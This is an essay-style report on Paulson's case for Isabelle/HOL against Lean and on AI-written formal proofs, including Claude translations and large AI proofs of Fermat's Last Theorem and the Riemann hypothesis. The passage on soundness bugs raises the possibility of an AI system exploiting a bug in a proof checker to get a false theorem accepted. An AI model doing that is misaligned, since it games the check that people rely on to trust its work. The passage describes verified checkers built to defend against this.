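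In 2023 Paulson argued that Lean's types had failed, because definitional equality forced Buzzard's group to discard its first definition of schemes. In *Schemes in Lean* (2021), Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues give a different main reason. They had used one explicit construction to define R[1/f], the ring that results from allowing division by f in a ring R. Their proof then needed to treat R[1/f][1/g] and R[1/fg] as the same ring. If R is the integers, for example, allowing division by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as allowing division by 6. But the construction produces fractions of fractions in the first case and plain fractions in the second, so the results are not equal even in ordinary set theory. One line of their textbook became several hundred lines of Lean. They solved the problem in their next version by accepting any ring with the right properties in place of the explicit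 construction.

Definitional equality did cause the group a separate difficulty, but a colleague showed them how to avoid it. Paulson's mistake is understandable, because Buzzard himself had written on his blog that the identity was unprovable for "Lean's version of equality". The Isabelle team never faced the main problem because it followed a different textbook, as did the third and final Lean version.

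ALEXANDRIA's other results tested the logic to different degrees. Paulson particularly feared field extensions, which add a root of a polynomial to a number system, as adding i to the real numbers gives the complex numbers. Every field has an algebraically closed extension, in which every non-constant polynomial has a root, but the proof takes an infinite series of extensions. Simple type theory could not express this series if each extension were a new type. Paulo Emílio de Vilhena and Martin Baillon nevertheless proved the theorem in Isabelle before anyone proved it in another proof assistant.

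The Balog–Szemerédi–Gowers theorem is more recent mathematics but a weaker test of whether Isabelle can do without dependent types. Roughly, if many pairs of numbers from a finite set have the same sums, then some large subset produces few different sums. The proof combines algebra, graph theory and probability, and the team formalised it in 2022 as one of several related results that took seven months in total. Since the theorem is about finite sets, its formalisation is better evidence for Isabelle's libraries than for doing without dependent types.

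### The trouble with manifolds

Fabian Immler and Bohua Zhan had a harder time with simple types in *Smooth Manifolds and Types to Sets for Linear Algebra in Isabelle/HOL* (2019). Every point of a manifold has its own tangent space, a flat space of the directions in which one can leave the point. Immler and Zhan needed vector spaces that occupy only part of a type, but Isabelle's linear algebra library dealt mostly with ones that fill a whole type. They converted the library automatically with a method called "types to sets", which adds a new rule to Isabelle's logic, so their success only partly supports simple type theory. Even so, to their knowledge theirs was the first formalisation of abstract smooth manifolds in any proof assistant. Macbeth acknowledged it in *An example of a manifold* (2021) before showing how to prove in Lean that a sphere is a smooth manifold.

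Schmoetten and Fleuriot (2024) describe a further restriction in *A Construction of the Lie Algebra of a Lie Group in Isabelle/HOL*. The laws of a type class can mention only one type variable, but a vector space needs two, one for the vectors and one for the numbers that scale them. Isabelle's main library therefore has a class only for vector spaces over the real numbers. Schmoetten and Fleuriot used locales, which can have any number of type variables.

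### Possible, but is it better?

These projects show that a great deal of modern mathematics can be formalised without dependent types. Paulson noted in November 2025 that people had stopped calling such types necessary and started saying that they give nicer proofs. He thought nobody had shown this. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* asserts an "overwhelming consensus" among mathematicians that dependent types suit formal mathematics better than Isabelle's logic. It cites no survey, but points to Lean's adoption by mathematicians from undergraduates to Fields medallists.

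Another argument for dependent types is that mathematicians already use them. Buzzard says they do so without knowing it, and Corfield, in *In Further Praise of Dependent Types*, traces the habit to everyday language. In "Every farmer who owns a donkey beats it", what "it" refers to depends on which farmer and which donkey the speaker has in mind. But sets can also depend on values, as V(n) and F(U) do, so the argument shows only that mathematicians need some kind of dependence.

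The work done since is better evidence for Lean. In October 2023 Buzzard, posting as xenaproject (2023), described the formalised part of arithmetic geometry as basically "what Lean has", plus the definition of a scheme in Isabelle and in Agda, another system with dependent types. Lean's larger community could explain this just as well as its logic, and existing libraries also matter. Before Isabelle had schemes, a post entitled *doing "all of pure mathematics" in type theory* predicted that they would be painful there and called them relatively painless in Lean, but said the reverse about real analysis.

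Paulson also points out that experienced users of dependent types often avoid them. In 2018 he quoted Coquelicot's developers, who were building a real analysis library for Coq and found the standard definitions of derivatives and integrals cumbersome because they used dependent types. In 2026 he added that dependent types are discouraged in Mathlib too. This supports his view that dependent types cause trouble, but users can still benefit from having them when they are convenient.

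### Automation and readable proofs

Paulson's strongest practical claim is that Isabelle has "the best automation anywhere", above all in Sledgehammer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Sledgehammer selects facts from the library that may help to prove the user's goal.
2. It sends the goal and the facts to external provers, such as E and Vampire.
3. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer tries to reconstruct it inside Isabelle, so that the kernel checks it.

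Nobody has to trust the external provers, and the resulting proof is often a single line. A typical example comes from the formalisation of schemes, which proves that an ideal (a special subset of a ring) contains the whole ring if it contains 1. The proof cites two known facts and uses Metis, a small prover inside Isabelle, to derive the result from them.

Some Lean users also admire Sledgehammer. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) calls it very powerful and suggests that it may be the main reason Isabelle/HOL is still widely used. In 2018 Paulson argued that more expressive logics are harder to automate. The work on schemes in Lean suggests why. When Buzzard's group replaced one region with an equal one, Lean reported a type error because the ring attached to the region had changed type.

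Lean's developers reply that their grind tactic refutes this argument. Grind reasons like an SMT solver (an automatic prover that combines logic with arithmetic and other theories), and they designed it for dependent types from the start. It shows that strong automation is possible in Lean. Paulson's ranking is still plausible, but he has not demonstrated it, since neither he nor Lean's developers report a comparison of grind with Sledgehammer. *From Solvers to Research* warns that how automated a system seems depends on its libraries, its external tools and the computing time allowed.

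Paulson's claim about legibility has more to do with Isabelle's proof language, Isar, than with types. In 2018 he compared a 51-line proof in HOL Light, which he called unintelligible, with his own Isabelle version. Both systems use simple types, but the Isabelle proof is easier to follow because Isar encourages users to state their intermediate results. By April 2026 Paulson accepted that Lean could be legible too, and wanted its users to take advantage of the features that allow it.

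### Universe levels, memory and speed

Isabelle's users don't have to deal with universes, the numbered levels in which Lean arranges types. In Lean every type is itself an object with a type. A type of all types would lead to a paradox like Russell's, so each universe belongs to the next one instead. A type at one level does not automatically belong to the higher ones, so Lean users sometimes have to keep track of the levels.

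Isabelle/HOL's simplicity comes with a much weaker logic than Lean's, but Paulson says the weakness hardly ever mattered. He could recall only a couple of ALEXANDRIA's proofs that needed the axioms of set theory, which Isabelle users can add, and those theorems mentioned set theory in their statements. Universes are still useful, however. A definition in Lean can refer to all the rings in a universe at once, while Isabelle's definition of a scheme needs an extra parameter.

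Paulson also objects to the proof objects that Lean stores. Isabelle's LCF approach makes them unnecessary, and in April 2026 he thought it "nuts" to waste tens of megabytes on them while memory was so expensive. He pointed out that Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so nothing can depend on which one it stores.

Lean's developers say that proof objects use less memory than people assume, because the kernel stores repeated parts once and Lean usually does not load the proofs of imported theorems. Proof objects also allow independent rechecking, which the developers consider more important than ever now that AI systems write very long proofs. Mathlib uses stored proofs to turn a theorem about multiplication into the corresponding one about addition by transforming its proof. Proof objects are therefore useful, though a proof assistant can work without them. Neither side gives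 measurements that settle how much memory they use in practice.

Paulson's evidence that Lean is slow is hearsay. In November 2025 he wrote that he heard "too many complaints about Lean's performance". In the 2020 discussion that Morrison joined, Jason Gross, who was writing a thesis on slow proof assistants, mainly Coq, attributed a large class of the slowdowns to the use or misuse of dependent types. The only reasons he could think of for using them were "it's fun" and "lots of people do it". Coq and Lean have similar logics, so his account makes Paulson's complaint credible, but their engineering differs, so it doesn't show how slow Lean is. Lean's developers say that compiled Lean programs can run nearly as fast as C, but this doesn't tell us how fast Lean checks proofs.

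### What Paulson concedes to Lean

Paulson has never claimed that simple type theory is the best foundation for mathematics. In 2018 he called it less expressive than its rivals and hoped people would be able to move proofs between systems. In 2023 he credited Lean's users with the most convincing demonstration that formalisation is valuable to mathematicians. This was the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which they spent about a year and a half checking a new theorem that its author, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, was worried about.

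In November 2025 Paulson envied Lean's huge community and its Blueprint tool for planning a formalisation. By April 2026 he was telling people whose colleagues know Lean and whose key prerequisites are in its libraries that "of course you should use Lean". He recommends Isabelle to those who are free to choose. That freedom is limited in some subjects. For example, a specialist in arithmetic geometry who chose Isabelle in 2023 would have found schemes already defined but would have had to build almost everything else.

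## What does Paulson make of the Lean community and of proofs written by AI?

Paulson admires what Lean's users have achieved but dislikes how some of them talk about it. In April 2026 he wrote that they had "lately accomplished astounding things". In the same post he complained that people who want to formalise mathematics now have to explain why they are not using Lean. This reminded him of the "cultism, insularity and conformity" that he left behind, along with dependent types, 40 years earlier.

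### How Lean won over mathematicians

Paulson traces Lean's rise among mathematicians to Hales. The landmark proofs had lacked elaborate objects, so Hales proposed a library of definitions without proofs to bring them in, and chose Lean for it. Buzzard heard about the idea and tried Lean for teaching. In December 2025 Paulson wrote that Buzzard had since "recruited a veritable army". Paulson got the idea of blogging from Buzzard, and regretted that his own blog had not had the same impact.

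Paulson thinks Lean's users also succeeded because they stopped insisting on constructive proofs. A constructive proof that something exists has to provide a way of finding it. The following proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational isn't constructive. Let c be √2^√2. If c is rational, take a = b = √2. If c is irrational, take a = c and b = √2, so that a^b = c^√2 = √2² = 2. Most mathematicians accept this proof, but constructivists reject it because it doesn't show whether c is rational. In Paulson's view, Rocq's users cared so much about constructive proofs, even where the idea was irrelevant, that they left mathematics to Lean. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gonthier formalised both the four colour theorem and the odd order theorem in Rocq.

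Another reason is Lean's library, Mathlib. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives it as the main reason for using Lean. People who choose a system for its library are not merely conforming, although the library is large because many others made the same choice.

Some of Paulson's irritation comes from remarks about Isabelle. In his January 2024 lecture, he listed what he hears from "Lean fans", including the charge that Isabelle's users never prove anything hard. He replied that his team had formalised work by two Fields medallists (Klaus Roth and Timothy Gowers), an Abel Prize winner (Endre Szemerédi) and Paul Erdős. He answered "Oh?" to the claim that Lean's proofs are nicer.

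### Scholze's doubts and Tao's theorem

The Liquid Tensor Experiment, for which Paulson had praised Lean's users in 2023, grew out of Scholze and Dustin Clausen's work on condensed mathematics, which rebuilds the theory of spaces so that algebraic methods work better on them. To bring in the real numbers, they needed a theorem about liquid vector spaces, and its proof was so intricate that Scholze doubted whether anyone else had gone through the details. On 5 December 2020 he asked for a machine check. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, records that a team led by Johan Commelin finished it on 14 July 2022. The check confirmed the theorem, and Scholze had written halfway through that he had learned the key idea of his own proof from the project.

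In December 2025, Paulson described this as the first time that machine assistance had confirmed brand-new mathematics that a Fields medallist had concerns about. The claim is narrow, because Hales's Flyspeck project had already settled the referees' doubts about his proof of the Kepler conjecture. But Flyspeck finished 16 years after Hales announced that proof, whereas Scholze had his answer while the theory was still being developed.

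Paulson has said much less about Terence Tao. His 2024 lecture listed the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem among new results that computers had often checked before the referees. The theorem is about sets of strings of n binary digits, added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. For a set A of such strings, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members. If A is a subgroup, meaning that it contains the zero string and every sum of its members, then A + A is no larger than A. The theorem is a kind of converse. If A + A has at most K times as many members as A, then A fits inside the union of at most 2K^12 shifted copies of some subgroup that is no larger than A.

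Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao proved this in November 2023. Watkins (2025), in *Proof assistants (part 2)*, notes that their 33-page paper relied on few outside results, which makes a paper much easier to formalise. Tao then organised a Lean formalisation that took about three weeks.

Paulson (2024), in *Two small examples by Fields medallists*, tried Isabelle on a little problem that Tao had posted with a solution in Lean. We have a decreasing sequence of real numbers a₀, a₁, a₂, … and non-negative numbers D₀, D₁, D₂, …, and each a_k is at most D_k − D_{k+1}. We want to show that a_k is at most D₀/(k + 1). Paulson's proof goes as follows:

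1. Since the sequence is decreasing, a_k is at most the average of a₀, …, a_k.
2. By the assumption, that average is at most the sum of the differences D₀ − D₁, D₁ − D₂, …, D_k − D_{k+1}, divided by k + 1.
3. In the sum everything cancels except D₀ − D_{k+1}, which is at most D₀.

Paulson's Isabelle text follows the same chain of inequalities. "I liked my proof more", he wrote, but he could no longer find Tao's post, so his readers could not compare the two.

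The other example in the post shows more about what Paulson wants from a proof. Gowers had noticed that a function from X to Y pairs off their members exactly when it preserves complements, meaning that it sends the points outside any subset A to precisely the points outside the image of A. Sledgehammer proved this in one step from eight library facts. Paulson advised against keeping such proofs, because they leave the reader "completely in the dark" about why the claim holds and are hard to repair when something changes. He split the claim into its two directions. One direction then needed only three facts, and the other was practically a calculation from the definitions.

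### Experiments with Claude

AI systems have since made opaque proofs far more common. Paulson reported his experiments with Claude in a talk, *AI and Isabelle* (2026). He used a free toolset that lets an AI agent edit a proof in Isabelle and respond to the results. He obtained a proof of Urysohn's metrisation theorem, a standard result in topology, by pasting in the source text of a written proof a few lines at a time. Proving that the Ramsey number R(3,6) is 18 was much harder. Paulson did not attempt the part showing that 17 points are not enough, because it would have required Claude to analyse a diagram.

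He also had Claude translate proofs from other systems. One was the 214-line HOL Light proof of Feuerbach's theorem, that the circle through the midpoints of a triangle's sides touches the circle inscribed in the triangle. The proof uses symmetry to save work. For example, it proves a fact about two circles assuming the first is no larger than the second, then swaps them to get the other case. Claude did most of the translation by itself but needed hints, including copies of what HOL Light displayed partway through the proof. The Isabelle version was nearly 1,500 lines long, lengthened by needless calculations, and Paulson cut it to 900, partly by automatic means.

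Paulson found this typical. Claude follows Isabelle's conventions, chooses sensible names and sets out its proofs in a readable structure. But it takes needlessly small steps and often repeats an argument when it could appeal to symmetry instead.

Translating the optional stopping theorem from Lean went more smoothly. The theorem is roughly that nobody can gain on average from a fair game by choosing when to stop, provided the number of rounds has a fixed limit. Claude needed two entries from Mathlib and finished within hours, without help. Paulson told his audience, "I have no idea whether it is correct".

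Mistakes in such a translation are most likely to be in the definitions. In this theorem, a player may use everything that has happened so far to decide when to stop. If Claude had defined a stopping rule as a number of rounds fixed in advance, Isabelle would still accept a proof that stopping brings no gain, but the theorem would not cover a gambler who leaves after three wins in a row.

### Are AI proofs like compiled code?

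In the same talk Paulson considered a comparison between AI and compilers. Compilers have turned programs into machine code since the 1950s, and hardly anyone looks at the result. Mathematicians could treat formal proofs the same way, by giving an AI system a paper and trusting whatever the kernel accepts.

Tao imagined something similar long before AI could do it. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), Tao predicted in 2014 that mathematicians would one day write papers for people to read, in a language that software would convert into formal proofs for a computer to read. If the software could not follow a step, they would get a "compilation error".

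Paulson rejects the comparison because mathematical texts, unlike programs, have gaps and errors, and formal proofs, unlike machine code, can be readable. He adds that an AI system might exploit a soundness bug, and that people want more from a proof than "computer says OK". He concludes that people must inspect machine-made proofs and make them readable.

Gaps in the source text are a weak reason for reading the whole formal proof. If an AI system fills a gap, the kernel checks what it put there. The theorem could still be misstated, but checking for that requires reading only the statement and its definitions. Buzzard gave an example of a misstatement on the Xena blog in November 2026. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, a^n + b^n is not equal to c^n". This is a valid statement in Lean, but it is false because Lean's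 natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Such mismatches are not always mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI released about 290 papers with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 whose code did not state the main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture about rings that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper.

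Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because the theorem would be false if its list of groups were missing an entry. The task is smaller for most papers. Taylor, who describes himself as probably the worst student in his Lean course, found that ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI systems had formalised his papers correctly.

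Reading the statement of a theorem is not enough to guard against soundness bugs, and reading the proof is a poor way to find them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. He still took the possibility seriously enough to write a better checker. His first attempt contained a small LCF-style kernel for set theory. Whenever the checker treated two expressions as definitionally equal, it also had to prove that they stood for the same set, which made it too slow for practical use. He then wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Paulson recommended the same kind of safeguard in July 2026, when he named Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as the ultimate choice for people who care most about soundness.

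Paulson's best reason for reading proofs is therefore that people want to understand and reuse them. Formalising by hand can help people understand a proof, as it did for Scholze. Taylor thinks formalising to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, but he lets AI write the Lean code when the aim is a quick check. An author who already understands the paper may gain little from reading that code.

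Paulson still writes proofs for people to read. In September 2026 he and Angeliki Koutsoukou-Argyraki published *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*. The full conjecture says that if a finite collection of sets contains the union of any two of its members, then some element belongs to at least half of the sets, unless the collection contains only the empty set. Paulson and Koutsoukou-Argyraki printed parts of their Isabelle proof to show how clearly a formal language can express such reasoning.

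### Proofs too long to read

Almost nobody will read the 100,000 lines on financial mathematics that Claude wrote for Traytel, whose guest post Paulson published a month later. Traytel wanted to surprise a visiting cousin, the mathematician Misha Shkolnikov, and chose one of Shkolnikov's papers on relative arbitrage, which means beating the market in a precise sense. He picked it partly because he knew so little about the subject that he would not be tempted to check on the agent every hour. One version of Claude drafted as much as its usage limits allowed, and another carried on from its notes. When the proof was finished, Traytel admitted that he was "in no position to discuss the mathematical aspects".

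This is close to the use of AI that Paulson had warned against. Traytel's ignorance does not weaken the proof, since the kernel's check does not depend on what he understands, but it makes him the wrong person to confirm the theorem's rather complex statement. His cousin, who understands the result, would be a much better judge if someone helped him read the Isabelle.

In September 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. Buzzard had a five-year grant of about £1 million to formalise part of a more modern proof. In *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, he described compiling and checking Anthropic's version. The code was over 13.4 million lines long, and his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Even there, compiling the code took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. He also ran a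 program that tests whether the code proves the intended statement, and the code passed. Anthropic's argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but others had already formalised a proof for the smaller odd primes.

Buzzard thought mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from the achievement, because he had already been 99.9% sure of the proof. He was excited instead by the prospect of machines checking new research as people write it, which would make refereeing less painful and expose papers that depend on results "known to the experts" but never properly proved. He still intends to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. Like Paulson, he wants people to understand the argument, but he is willing to explain it in a document separate from the code that proves the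 theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test, because nobody had a trusted proof to begin with. It says that, apart from the negative even numbers, every point where a certain function equals zero has real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof written with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Several checks followed, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose checkers included Breitner's con-leche, certified the proof the next day. Nobody could have read it in that time, but Mathlib contained a short statement of the hypothesis that people had written before any proof existed, so the communities could be sure what the code proved without following how it did so.

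Alpöge posted a shorter version, of 76,000 lines, on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that it also checks. This is the kind of tidying Paulson had asked for, on a much larger scale than his work on Feuerbach's theorem. The shorter version is about six times as long as his Ramsey proof, so a determined group could study it. But the communities had accepted the theorem four days before this version appeared. Paulson is right that people should make such proofs readable, but they don't need to do so before believing the result.

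The opposite danger is that people produce formal proofs faster than anyone can organise them. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports formalising a major theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, in 414,000 lines of Lean. (Autoformalisation means using AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into formal proofs.) Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, wants AI systems to do this for all known mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic but object to the haste. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they warn that a badly done effort would waste resources at best and would more likely "do lasting damage". Paulson's demand for readable proofs is most convincing here, because other people have to build on a library and keep it working for years.

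### Does the choice of system still matter?

In April 2026 Paulson predicted that people would no longer have to worry about which proof assistant to choose, because AI can easily translate well-structured proofs from one system to another. In the same paragraph, though, he wrote that AI was making the differences between systems starker. In his talk he argued for Isabelle on the grounds that AI proofs are messy and Sledgehammer can simplify them. These views are consistent if a user can write in whichever system gives the most readable proofs and translate the result for users of other systems.

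The best evidence for the prediction comes from Josef Urban, a researcher on automated reasoning. Hales recounts that in January 2026 Urban announced that AI had formalised large parts of a topology textbook, producing 130,000 lines in two weeks. Urban used Megalodon, a system with only a minimal library. He expected such work to become easy "regardless of which proof assistant is used", and his group later repeated the experiment in HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL. If AI can formalise a textbook in any of these systems, users may not even need translations. But in July, Kaliszyk's *Formal Proof with LLMs* (2026) still listed the choice of proof assistant and library as an open question.

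So far, AI has made Lean more dominant. Asher points out that the best-known AI provers, from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all write their proofs in Lean. These proofs add to the Lean code that people and AI systems can build on, which gives new projects another reason to use Lean.

Translation also works less consistently than Paulson's prediction suggests. In his tests, Claude handled Lean proofs well but needed many hints for HOL Light, whose proofs are longer and less structured. The translator must also check that a theorem's definitions mean the same thing in both systems. Claude translated the optional stopping theorem from Lean to Isabelle within hours, but Paulson could not vouch for the result.
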